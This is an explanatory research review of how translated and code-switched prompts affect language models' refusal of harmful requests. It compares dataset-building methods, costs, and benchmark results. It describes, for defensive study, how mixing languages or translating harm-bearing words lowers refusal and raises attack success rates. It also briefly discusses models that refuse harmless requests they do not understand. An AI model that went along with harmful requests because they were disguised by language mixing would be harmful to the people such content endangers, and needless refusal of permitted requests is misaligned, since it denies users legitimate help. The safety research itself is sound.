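To see whether translating a phrase alone makes the translation worse, Zhou and colleagues translated the results back into English and measured how closely they matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Chinese, whole sentences scored 0.794 and phrases translated separately scored 0.787. In Spanish, the scores were 0.895 and 0.887. Neither difference was statistically detectable. This measure compares spelling rather than meaning, and like any back-translation check, it can miss a word translated in the wrong sense.

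The harm-bearing spans came back less accurately than the instructions (0.761 against 0.813 in Chinese, and 0.876 against 0.898 in Spanish). Some of this gap may reflect length, since harm-bearing spans are longer and the measure is sensitive to length. But the gap is also consistent with the harmful part of a prompt being harder to translate.

### Which phrase affects refusal?

Zhou and colleagues sent the prompts to four models in October 2026, all smaller or older than the best models of the time. The table below shows how much more often each model refused when only the instruction was in the other language than when only the harm-bearing span was, with 95% confidence intervals.

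| Model | Refusal rate, all English | Spanish difference (points) | Chinese difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | +5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | +1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

The three differences of 5.3 points look significant individually, but the researchers had planned six tests on Gemini and DeepSeek, and running more tests makes a false positive more likely. None of the three remained significant after the Holm correction, which adjusts for this, though the two Spanish differences did when a second judge scored the replies. Mistral's Spanish difference remained clearly significant even when the correction covered twelve tests across all four models. However, the researchers added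 Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the first results, so they treat that finding as exploratory.

Averaged over the three instruction languages, translating the harm-bearing span into Chinese lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 8.3 points, and translating it into Spanish lowered Gemini's rate by 6.7 points and DeepSeek's by 6.3. All three effects survived correction for the main experiment's 46 tests. DeepSeek showed no clear effect in Chinese. Translating the instruction lowered refusal by only 1.1 to 2.3 points, and none of those effects was statistically detectable.

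The position of the foreign words may not fully explain the differences in the table, because the amount of foreign text also differed. The Chinese harm-bearing spans averaged 14.3 characters, compared with 5.3 for the instructions. Poor translation is a less likely explanation. When the prompts were split by which of the two spans had come back from translation more accurately, the three 5.3-point differences stayed positive in both halves, though the smaller halves gave imprecise estimates.

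Zhou and colleagues also tested 50 harmless prompts and found no clear differences, but a sample that small could easily miss one. They collected whole-sentence translations as well but left them out of these comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixed prompts lead to more or fewer refusals than full translations.

The results suggest that it matters which phrase is translated in training data. Models already refuse nearly as often when the instruction is in Spanish and the harmful part is in English, so training on such examples may add little. The gap is larger when the harmful part is not in English, and a translation error in that part can also change the label.

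### Blending full translations with a language model

In the third method, the developer gives a language model a prompt and one or more full translations of it, and asks for a single version that mixes the languages. For example, *SpeechJBB* (2026), a safety test that uses spoken prompts, did this with a text and one translation. Because each translation covers the whole sentence, the model doesn't have to guess which dictionary sense of a word applies. But it can still leave out part of the meaning or repeat it.

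The best-known code-switched safety dataset is *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (CSRT), which Yoo and colleagues released in 2024 and published at the 2025 ACL conference. For each of MultiJail's 315 prompts, they asked GPT-4o to combine the ten language versions into one sentence that uses all ten languages, but the results contain 7.83 languages on average. English accounts for 20.9% of the words and each of the other languages for 7.5% to 10.4%.

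CSRT doesn't save any translation, because it starts with nine full translations of every prompt and then adds a step to mix them. Errors in MultiJail's translations can pass into the mixed prompts.

The blending adds errors of its own. Yoo and colleagues print six sample prompts with a translation of each word. In one, "tell" appears twice and "jokes" three times, each time in a different language. In another, about firearms, the word "illegal" is missing. The most serious change is in a prompt about a poison. The English original says that the writer intends suicide, but the mixed version doesn't mention it, so a model that misses the danger may do so because the prompt has changed. GPT-4o helped produce the word translations, so they may contain mistakes too, but such mistakes would not easily explain these changes.

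The samples also don't look like something a bilingual person would write. One has seven switches in about 12 words, or 0.58 per word, more than twice the rate in the Egyptian conversations.

### What CSRT measured

Yoo and colleagues tested their prompts in May and June 2024, on models that are now very old. They also made a second version of the dataset, in which a language model translated the English prompts itself before mixing the languages. GPT-4o judged each reply for harm, refusal, and whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

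| Model | ASR, English | ASR, mixed from human translations | ASR, mixed from model translations | Understood, English | Understood, mixed from human translations | Understood, mixed from model translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 29.5% | 22.7% | 94.2% | 65.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 26.0% | 23.5% | 89.1% | 67.2% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 95.4% | 80.3% | 89.9% |
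| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3% | 33.6% | 31.8% | 97.2% | 78.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5% | 46.7% | 41.1% | 90.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1% | 43.2% | 35.3% | 91.1% | 70.2% | 82.2% |

Across these six models, average ASR more than doubled, from 14.2% on English prompts to 30.4% on mixed ones. This doesn't match the paper's headline claim that mixed prompts produce 46.7% more successful attacks. That figure may have come from the table, where 46.7% is Qwen's ASR on mixed prompts.

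Much of the increase also appears with MultiJail's full translations into Javanese, where the average ASR was 26.0%, about four points lower than with the mixed prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet's ASR was higher in Javanese (8.9%) than on the mixed prompts. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude's low scores reflect its training data, since most MultiJail prompts come from a dataset that Anthropic, Claude's developer, had published.

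Every model refused code-switched prompts more often when they were built from model translations than when they were built from human translations, and the attack success rate was lower or practically the same. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model translations are more formal and direct, which makes the harmful intent easier to detect, while the human translations contain slang and jargon. This fits with the loss of slang in other translated prompts.

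Other explanations are possible. Some of the human translations were wrong, which would make the mixtures harder to understand. Only the second version's instructions told the model to put each word in a different language from the others. The judge also counted a clear refusal as a sign that the model had understood. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 54% to 67% between the two versions, which may account for part of the rise in its understanding score from 67% to 87%.

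Mixing ten languages makes even harmless questions harder for a model to answer. Yoo and colleagues used the same method on general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.4% in English to 70.9%. So when a model refuses fewer CSRT prompts, part of the reason may be that it doesn't understand them.

*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2024) tested four guard models on the same data. All four did worse on prompts that mixed ten languages in a sentence than on the English prompts. Only one did worse on the mixed prompts than on the full translations, and by less than two points.

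### Can better instructions produce more natural mixtures?

CSRT's extreme mixing was a choice, and a developer can ask for mixing closer to real speech. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite factual questions in 16 mixed varieties, such as Hindi–English in both Hindi and Latin script. The researchers compared instructions to switch at random, switch naturally, keep English grammar, and keep the other language's grammar.

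Native speakers found the mixtures more natural when the other language supplied the grammar. Models answered slightly better when English supplied it, with an average score of 14.9 compared with 14.4 (and 16.9 for the original English questions). This is awkward for safety datasets that put foreign words into English sentences, since models handle those mixtures better but speakers find them less natural. A developer who wants prompts like those Hindi speakers write should probably start with a Hindi sentence and put English phrases into it, which requires a good Hindi translation.

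Checking whether a mixture is natural is also difficult. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (2025) argues that the test should be whether a text mixes languages as a bilingual person might, rather than whether it contains words from both. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) notes that many automatic scores correlate only weakly with human ratings.

### Does replacing fewer words avoid translation errors?

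Replacing fewer words leaves fewer places for translation errors, but how often each method mistranslates the harmful words matters more. An error in those words can make an example's label false, while an error in the surrounding text often leaves the label correct.

Suppose full translation distorts the harmful words in a share *p* of prompts. A mixed dataset replaces those words in a share *r* of prompts, and distorts them in a share *q* of the cases where it does. The share of prompts with distorted harmful words is then

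*p* for full translation, and *r* × *q* for the mixed dataset.

If a program replaces a single harmful word with a probability of 0.4, the mixed dataset has fewer distorted prompts than the fully translated one as long as *q* is less than 2.5 times *p*. The reduction comes entirely from the 60% of prompts in which the harmful word is still in English. Among the prompts in which the word is replaced, the error rate is *q*.

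For a dictionary, *q* is probably higher than *p*, because the dictionary ignores context. For separately translated phrases, Zhou and colleagues' back-translations suggest that the two are similar, though only for Chinese and Spanish. For blended translations, *q* includes the errors in the full translations and any that blending adds.

Partial replacement avoids errors in the sentence frame, including stilted phrasing, but mostly doesn't avoid errors in the words that matter most. It either leaves those words in English or translates them with about the same risk of error as full translation, and sometimes a greater risk. However, a reviewer can concentrate on one phrase per prompt instead of checking a whole sentence.

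## What does each method cost, and which languages can it reach?

Code-switching is cheaper than full translation because it replaces only part of each prompt, but machine translation is now so cheap that the saving is under $2,000 for a dataset of ordinary size.

### Translating the text

Suppose a developer wants to translate 3,000 prompt-answer pairs, averaging 750 characters per pair, into 40 languages. The English text is 2.25 million characters, so the translations total about 90 million. At six characters per word, including the space, that is 15 million words.

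For dictionary-based code-switching, the developer might translate only a list of 2,000 harm-bearing terms into 40 languages, which makes 80,000 entries. If the entries average two words, they total 160,000 words, or 960,000 characters.

Google's standard system cost $20 per million characters in August 2026, and its translation language model cost $10 per million characters of input plus $10 per million of output, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing*. The table assumes the output is 6% longer than the input, as in Google's pricing example. Professional translation rates vary widely between languages, so the 10 cents a word is only an illustration. Each extra cent per word would add $150,000 to the cost of full translation.

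| Translator | Full translation | List of 2,000 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google's standard system | $1,800 | $19 |
| Google's translation language model | $1,860 | $20 |
| Professionals, at an assumed 10 cents a word | $1,500,000 | $16,000 |

In every row, translating the list costs about a ninetieth as much as translating the whole dataset, but this saves less than $2,000 with machine translation and nearly $1.5 million with professionals. Few developers could pay professionals to translate the whole dataset. *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) provides 6.1 million professionally translated words in 115 low-resource languages, and full translation in this example would need about two and a half times as many.

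The comparison overstates how much the list saves, because mixed prompts still need answers. The developer can keep the English refusals for free or generate new ones in the other languages. A developer using full translation can also generate the answers and translate only the prompts, which costs $360 if prompts make up a fifth of the text.

The other code-switching methods save less. Blending starts from full translations, so it always costs more than full translation alone. Translating one phrase per prompt requires little translation, but a person or a program has to mark the phrases. Zhou and colleagues used three language models for this and kept 190 of their 300 prompts after checks. At that rate, a developer would need about 4,700 seed prompts to get 3,000.

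The list has a clearer advantage for very large datasets, because its cost stays the same however many prompts the developer mixes. In each language, translating the list costs about as much as translating 32 pairs in full. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) used Google's service to translate about 39,000 model responses into 132 languages, producing over 5 million translations. If those responses also averaged 750 characters, translating them at Google's published price would cost about $79,000.

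### Paying people to check it

Human review quickly costs more than machine translation. The estimates below assume that a speaker earns $25 an hour and needs two minutes to compare a translated pair with the original, 30 seconds to check the replaced phrase in a mixed prompt, and 20 seconds to check a list entry.

| What speakers check | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 120,000 translated pairs | 4,000 | $100,000 |
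| The replaced phrase in 120,000 mixed prompts | 1,000 | $25,000 |
| All 80,000 list entries | 444 | $11,100 |
| A sample of 100 translated pairs per language | 133 | $3,300 |

These times are guesses, but even if they are double the true times, checking a sample of 100 pairs per language costs nearly as much as machine-translating the whole dataset. Code-switching can therefore save a lot of money when people check everything. But the cheapest check, in which a speaker sees only the list, is also the weakest, because the speaker can confirm that "droga" is a correct translation of "drug" without knowing which sense a prompt will need.

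For some languages, finding reviewers is harder than paying them. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 harmful English prompts, partly by adapting existing ones, and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Because qualified Yoruba annotators were scarce, they used Google Translate and had a native linguist correct the output. Only two annotators per language judged the models' replies. Checking a list of terms would be a better use of such reviewers' time than checking thousands of full prompts.

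Reviewers also have to read unpleasant material. With full translation, a reviewer may read 3,000 harmful prompts in each language. Reviewers who check a list instead avoid most of the descriptions of violence or abuse, although a list of slurs is still unpleasant. DPO data is probably worse than either, because it also contains harmful replies. Anyanwu and colleagues paid their annotators and warned them about the content. A larger project might also need shorter shifts and counselling, which the estimates above don't include.

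### Training on finely split scripts

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. The tokenizer, which divides the text, often keeps common English words whole but splits words in less common languages and scripts into many pieces. The same dataset can therefore contain several times as many tokens in another language, and training costs rise with the number of tokens.

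The extra cost is small for a dataset of this size. Fifteen million English words make about 20 million tokens. Suppose the translations need three times as many, or 60 million. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the data with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. A modern AI chip can do that in an hour or two. Mixed prompts need fewer tokens because they keep their English frame, but this saves very little money.

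The greater harm from splitting words into small tokens may be to the model's understanding. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and linked fragmented tokens to weaker representations of meaning and less reliable refusals. If so, the developer may need more or better examples in those languages, which would cost much more than the additional computing.

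### How many languages do word lists cover?

Google's commercial service can translate more than 100 language pairs, according to Google Cloud's *What is Cloud Translation?*. Upadhayay and Behzadan used it to translate into 132 languages. The open translation model NLLB covers about 200 languages.

Word lists can be made by having people translate entries or by compiling existing dictionaries. For *GATITOS* (2023), the published version of *Bilex Rx*, Jones, Caswell and colleagues had people translate about 4,000 short English entries into 170 languages, nearly all low-resource. By 2025 the list covered 176 languages. PanLex, a free database, combines 2,500 dictionaries to provide word and phrase translations for more than 5,000 languages.

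The carefully made list covers no more languages than machine translation does, although it includes many that conventional systems don't support. Only PanLex covers thousands more languages.

PanLex is also much less reliable. Jones and colleagues trained translation models with 177 of its languages, chosen mostly because test sets existed for them. They estimated that each GATITOS entry improved translation between 3 and 39 times as much as each PanLex entry, depending on the test. With larger models and ten times as much data, most of the benefit from word lists disappeared, except in languages with GATITOS entries. For some languages with only PanLex entries, translation was worse than without them. A developer who relied on PanLex to advertise safety data in 5,000 languages would probably be greatly exaggerating the data's usefulness.

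GATITOS has a different limitation for safety data. It consists mainly of frequent English words, numbers, days, months and the names of languages, and 93% of its entries are single words. Most harm-bearing terms are not among the most common English words, so a program using GATITOS could replace much of the wording around a harmful phrase but often not the phrase itself. The developer would still have to commission translations of the 2,000 harm-bearing terms.

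### What does a word list leave out?

A word list gives dictionary forms without the grammar that real sentences need. In Swahili, "I love you" is one word, "ninakupenda". "Ni" means I, "na" marks the present tense, "ku" means you and "penda" means love. A list that translates "love" as "penda" supplies only the last part.

It also leaves out most idioms, since their meaning doesn't come from the separate words. Anyanwu and colleagues point out that Yoruba proverbs and cultural expressions often have no direct English equivalent, so an English word list wouldn't contain them. Because a dictionary program puts Yoruba words into English sentences, the model isn't trained on whole requests phrased as a Yoruba speaker would phrase them. It also doesn't learn to write refusals in Yoruba unless the developer obtains them separately.

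Jones and colleagues measured how much this missing material matters for translation. They used chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters it shares with a human translation. These are the scores for translating from English into 24 languages on one of their two test sets:

- 21.1 without a word list or the additional sentence translations
- 24.4 with word pairs from GATITOS and PanLex
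- 33.6 with trusted sentence translations instead
- 34.2 with both

On one test set, the word pairs improved translation about a quarter as much as the sentences did, and added little once the model had sentences. On the other, they improved it about 40% as much. These results suggest that a word list is mostly useful where a developer can't get sentences, although they measure translation quality rather than refusal, and a model may not need good grammar to recognise a harmful request.

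The mixing itself may not be necessary for learning vocabulary, because training on the word list alone worked about as well as putting the words into sentences. In GATITOS languages for which the model had no other translations, training on isolated word pairs improved chrF by 5.1 points, and training the model to reconstruct ordinary sentences from code-switched versions improved it by 4.8. Using both improved it by 7.0.

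A developer may be able to get sentences in more languages than conventional translation systems support, because language models can also translate. Caswell and colleagues tested several on translation into low-resource languages:

| Translator | 80 low-resource languages (chrF) | 38 that conventional systems support (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | – | 43.2 |
| NLLB | – | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 38.9 | 42.6 |
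| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o | 29.9 | 35.4 |

The best language models scored nearly as well as Google Translate where both could be used, and their scores were only a few points lower on the wider group of languages. Ten well-chosen example translations raised Claude's score on the wider group to 39.7 and GPT-4o's to 34.1. Much newer models probably do better, which would leave fewer languages where a word list is the only option.

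These scores don't show whether the translations are good enough for safety training. Caswell and colleagues couldn't check the fluency of even their professional translations, because for some of the languages they had no trusted speakers outside the translation agency and no trusted language models.

### From 50 languages to 132

X-Guard, a guard model by Upadhayay and Behzadan, illustrates the difference between covering a language and working well in it. It translates a text into English, and a second model labels the translation safe or unsafe. The translator is based on mBART-50, an open model that could already translate about 50 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan extended it to 132 languages by training it further on their machine-translated responses.

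The extra training raised the average chrF from 40.1 to 56.6 in the original languages and from 15.0 to 39.2 in the new ones. After it, the new languages scored about as high as the original ones had before it.

Upadhayay and Behzadan then tested the whole system on 500 responses, first in English and then in Google translations of them. It labelled 97.2% correctly in English and an average of 70.4% in the other languages. The results varied widely:

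| Language | In the original translator? | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Yes | 85.0% |
| German | Yes | 82.8% |
| Bulgarian | No | 78.5% |
| Swahili | Yes | 72.4% |
| Spanish | Yes | 70.8% |
| French | Yes | 70.4% |
| Amharic | No | 65.7% |
| Igbo | No | 60.3% |
| Yoruba | No | 59.2% |
| Hausa | No | 57.9% |
| Bambara | No | 54.4% |

Since 273 of the 500 English responses were unsafe, a program that labelled everything unsafe would be right 54.6% of the time. X-Guard was no more accurate than that in Bambara, so its coverage of the language is only nominal.

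The second model always reads English, so most of the drop must come from translation. Google's translations may have caused some of the errors, since each test response went from English into another language and back. The extra training also seems to have made the translator worse at some languages it could already translate. Its Spanish translations got worse on all three quality measures. Llama Guard 3, which officially supports only eight languages, did much better than X-Guard in Spanish (80.6% of responses labelled correctly) and French (87.2%), but worse in Hindi (72.8%). Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that adding so many languages with limited data lowered quality across languages.

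Accuracy on what people actually write may be even lower, because Upadhayay and Behzadan used Google's translations for both training and testing, and they acknowledge that the system struggles with slang and cultural references. But their translator was small and old, and a stronger one might avoid many of these errors. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which translating text into English before classifying it beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages.

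### African languages and everyday mixing

X-Guard's weak results in several African languages are consistent with the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. They name only three benchmarks for African languages, one of which is mainly about scientific questions and truthfulness, and find that methods such as cross-lingual transfer and synthetic data have had little validation in these languages. They expect only marginal gains from these methods as long as the underlying models have seen so little text in the languages. That would limit both full translation and code-switching, because a model can't learn a language from a few thousand translated prompts or a word list.

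They favour data written by native speakers over translated benchmarks and describe code-switching as common in Africa. That is a reason to collect mixed-language prompts from speakers, but replacing random words using a dictionary would be a poor substitute.

Nigerian Pidgin is a creole that draws much of its vocabulary from English, and its speakers often switch between the two. Replacing only the harm-bearing nouns in an English prompt would change little, since many of those nouns are the same in Pidgin, and the result would still read as English. The differences are mostly in small grammatical words such as "dey", which marks an ongoing action, as in "Wetin you dey do?" ("What are you doing?"). A good full translation into Pidgin would include these words and already contains a lot of English vocabulary. Anyanwu and colleagues had a native speaker translate their prompts into Pidgin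 without machine translation.

They tested six models, all now old, and people judged a 30% sample of the replies. The averages across the models were:

| Measure | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 36% | 30% | 10% |
| ASR (harmful replies) | 26% | 31% | 19% |
| Replies showing understanding | 79% | 68% | 40% |

Refusals carried over from English to Pidgin much better than to Yoruba, probably because Pidgin shares vocabulary with English. Yoruba had the lowest attack success rate, but largely because several models didn't understand the prompts. Qwen3 32B understood 8% of them and gave harmful replies to 1%. GPT-4o Mini understood far more and gave harmful replies to 41%, compared with 18% in English.

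The understanding scores may be unreliable. GPT-4o Mini scored only 50% for understanding the English prompts and refused 47% of them, so the annotators may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. They can't have done the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which refused 69% and scored 98% for understanding.

Gemini also refused 67% of the Pidgin prompts and 55% of the Yoruba ones, so poor refusal in these languages isn't inevitable. A developer with a model like that might need relatively little extra safety data in Pidgin. If the model understands only 8% of Yoruba prompts, the developer would do better to spend the money on ordinary Yoruba text first.

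## Do translated tests and mixed-language tests find the same failures?

A model might answer a harmful request in Yoruba because it doesn't recognize the Yoruba words that make the request harmful. It might answer the same request in mixed Yoruba and English for another reason, perhaps because the mixture is unlike anything in its safety training. Training on translations could then fix the first failure but not the second.

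### The same prompts, translated and mixed

*Minionese* comes closest to a direct comparison, because it tests two Google Translate versions of the same 385 harmful prompts, one fully translated and one with only the harm-bearing words translated. Its 18 languages fall into four tiers by the amount of training data available, from English and Spanish at the top to Yoruba and Guaraní at the bottom. The three models tested, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, are small and now old.

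Llama's failure rate on fully translated prompts rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the lower two. It rose less steeply on mixed-language prompts. In Yoruba, Llama failed on 100% of the translated prompts and 82% of the mixed ones. In Zulu, it failed on 97% of the translated prompts and 85% of the mixed ones.

The paper's summary doesn't fit these figures well. It ranks mixing as the most effective condition in the lowest tier and full translation as one of the least effective. But Llama averaged nearly 80% under full translation in that tier. Its mixed scores for Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní were 82%, 85% and 46%, so the other two languages would have to average around 90% for mixing to score higher overall. The ranking fits Aya better, since it averaged about 35% under full translation and its mixed scores for the same three languages were 62%, 62% and 42%. Whether mixed or fully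 translated prompts cause more failures seems to depend on the model.

The mixed prompts may also be poor examples of mixing. In a harmless Japanese example, the phrase "encouraging peace and support" keeps the English word order, with the verb first, but Japanese puts the verb last. This suggests the program translated word by word. So in languages the models know well, some failures may come from garbled Japanese or German rather than from the change of language.

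*Minionese* counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure. A filter removes replies that are very short or in the wrong language, but a fluent, off-topic reply in Yoruba still counts. Other researchers also counted non-refusals when they tested Llama-3.1-8B on translated Yoruba prompts, but they found lower failure rates, 82.9% in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and 79.2% in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. These rates differ from the one in *Minionese* by about as much as the 18-point gap between translated and mixed Yoruba, although that gap was measured within a single study with one judge.

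Counting only harmful replies gives a much lower failure rate. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the same Llama model on 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages, including Yoruba. A guard model labelled 7% to 11% of the replies in each of the other languages as unsafe, and none of the English replies. The prompts and translation system differed from those in *Minionese*, and a small guard model may miss harm in Yoruba. Even so, a model that refuses almost no Yoruba prompts may give harmful answers to relatively few of them. The researchers concluded that their test had measured the model's capability rather than its safety.

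### Answers that neither refuse nor comply

Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a blog post by a volunteer team, gives examples of these other replies. The team tested Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful prompts mixing English with Hindi or Romanian. Some replies were in the wrong language, some translated the prompt instead of answering it, and some were incoherent. The team labeled these replies separately as "confused".

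When replies were labeled only as safe or harmful, 96% of Tiny Aya's were safe. But only 66% of all replies were refusals, and about 30% were confused. In an experiment on harmful fine-tuning, versions of the model fine-tuned on English data gave confused replies 44% to 45% of the time. The post doesn't include the number of prompts, and the team warns that fine-tuning results depended heavily on the training settings. They also don't claim that confused replies are unsafe. A better model would understand the same prompts and then either refuse or comply, and the team can't predict which.

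Confused replies could make either training method look better than it is. The first row below shows Tiny Aya before fine-tuning, and the other two are invented examples of how safety training might change it.

| Model | Refused | Confused | Harmful | "Safe" with a two-way label | ASR if every non-refusal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | 66% | 30% | 4% | 96% | 34% |
| Understands less after training | 55% | 43% | 2% | 98% | 45% |
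| Refuses whatever it doesn't understand | 94% | 2% | 4% | 96% | 6% |

The second model refuses less often, but it looks slightly safer when responses are labeled only as safe or unsafe because it has become worse at following the prompt. Badly translated training data could have this effect, as could mixed-language data whose answers switch unpredictably between languages.

The third model looks much safer if every non-refusal counts as a failure, but it gives just as many harmful answers as before. It would probably also refuse harmless requests that it doesn't understand. Either method could produce a model like this if the training data contained many refusals and few ordinary answers. To catch both problems, a tester needs three labels and a set of harmless prompts.

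*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) labels replies safe, unsafe or invalid but reports only the unsafe rates, so readers can't tell how many of the other replies were safe and how many were invalid.

### Newer models with three labels

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled much newer models' replies to harmful prompts as refused, jailbroken (harmful) or deflected, meaning the reply neither refused nor gave the harmful content. Across 16 models, the refusal rate fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages. Harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, while deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Deflections therefore account for 14 of the 15.4 percentage points by which refusals fell.

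They also made mixed-language versions of 343 of their prompts. A language model wrote these by following examples from bilingual speakers, and human annotators corrected the results. The mixed prompts use the African language's grammar with some English words, the reverse of those in *Minionese*. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over the African languages.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, translated | Refused, mixed | Harmful, English | Harmful, translated | Harmful, mixed |
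|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 53.3% | 63.4% | 23.6% | 26.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 75.9% | 82.7% | 9.3% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.2% | 70.1% | 75.9% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.1% | 40.9% | 64.2% | 22.7% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 70.9% | 74.4% | 19.8% | 12.2% | 11.3% |

All five models refused the mixed prompts more often than the full translations, and gave slightly fewer harmful answers. Their refusal rates on mixed prompts were within seven points of their rates in English. The English words seem to help the models understand the requests, and these models mostly refuse harmful requests they understand. Individual languages don't always follow the average. For example, DeepSeek-3.2's rate of harmful answers was five points higher on mixed Yoruba prompts than on translated ones.

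The small differences in harmful answers deserve little weight because the judge, GPT-4.1, was unreliable. In a check of 1,500 replies, its label matched the majority of three native speakers only 65% of the time, with 80% agreement in Swahili and 57% in Amharic.

Mixing seems to cause more trouble when English is absent. *SpeechJBB* tested nine speech models on spoken harmful prompts in five European languages:

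| Prompt | Refused | Deflected | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English mixed with another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

The researchers argue that poor comprehension doesn't explain these failures, because several of the most vulnerable models did well on separate comprehension tests. They are probably right about some of the harmful answers. But refusals fell by 11.8 points between the first row and the last, and deflections account for 7.3 of those points, so part of the drop may still come from models misunderstanding the prompt.

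### Does it matter how natural the mixture is?

Some older models did far worse on mixed prompts than on English ones. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on culturally sensitive prompts. Each mixed prompt took its grammar and about 60% of its content from one of ten languages, and the rest from English. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful.

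| Model | General prompts, English | General prompts, mixed | Local prompts, English | Local prompts, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

The local prompts concern sensitivities specific to one culture, such as caste in India. The models gave harmful answers to many of these even in English, so mixing languages could add fewer harmful answers.

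The study has no fully translated version of the prompts, so it can't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of simply using another language. A prompt that is 60% Hindi might fail mainly because of the Hindi. If so, a full Hindi translation would fail at least as often.

Banerjee and colleagues argue that models fail on mixed text because the words signalling harm lose their influence. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input word contributed to the output. In one English question about immigrants, "destruction" scored 0.92 out of 1. In the mixed version, the Hindi equivalent "nuksan" scored 0.33, and the model gave a prejudiced answer it had avoided in English. However, the method measures each word's influence on the answer the model gave. Since the two answers differed, the lower score may be a result of the changed answer rather than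 its cause.

In a second experiment, Banerjee and colleagues tested whether translating only the harmful words has the same effect. They started with English questions, replaced the most toxic words with translations, and asked Mistral to answer in mixed language. For Bengali, the attack success rate was 64% with naturally mixed questions, 28% with one toxic word replaced and 18% with two. For Spanish, the rates were 76%, 51% and 39%. When less toxic words were replaced instead, the rate averaged 64% to 65%, compared with 72% for natural mixing.

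They conclude that translating the toxic words doesn't harm safety. That is plausible for Bengali, where the rates were close to the 20% rate for fully English questions, but not for Spanish, where they were at least twice the English rate of 19%.

The result also seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that translating the harmful part of a prompt lowers refusal more than translating the instruction. This may be partly because one study measured harmful answers and the other measured refusals, and a model that doesn't know the harmful word may give neither.

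In a dataset, replacing a few harmful words is a poor substitute for natural language mixing. A model could pass a test made by word replacement and still fail when a bilingual user writes a Hindi sentence with English words in it.

### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

Researchers have tried to explain these failures by looking inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations for many harmful prompts and for many harmless ones, then subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction *v* that points from harmless towards harmful. Each prompt *x*, with activations *h*(*x*), then gets a score

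*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model scores each prompt for harm and refuses when the score passes 6. Harmful English prompts score around 10 and harmless ones around 2. If harmful and harmless prompts in another language both score around 3, the model isn't detecting the harm, and moving the threshold won't help. If they score around 5 and 1, the model is detecting the harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. The model's replies would look the same in both cases.

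Wang and colleagues found that the refusal mechanism is largely shared between languages. When they took the refusal direction from English prompts and removed it from the activations of several models, the models complied with most harmful prompts in all the languages tested. Directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute failures outside English to overlap between the models' representations of harmful and harmless prompts.

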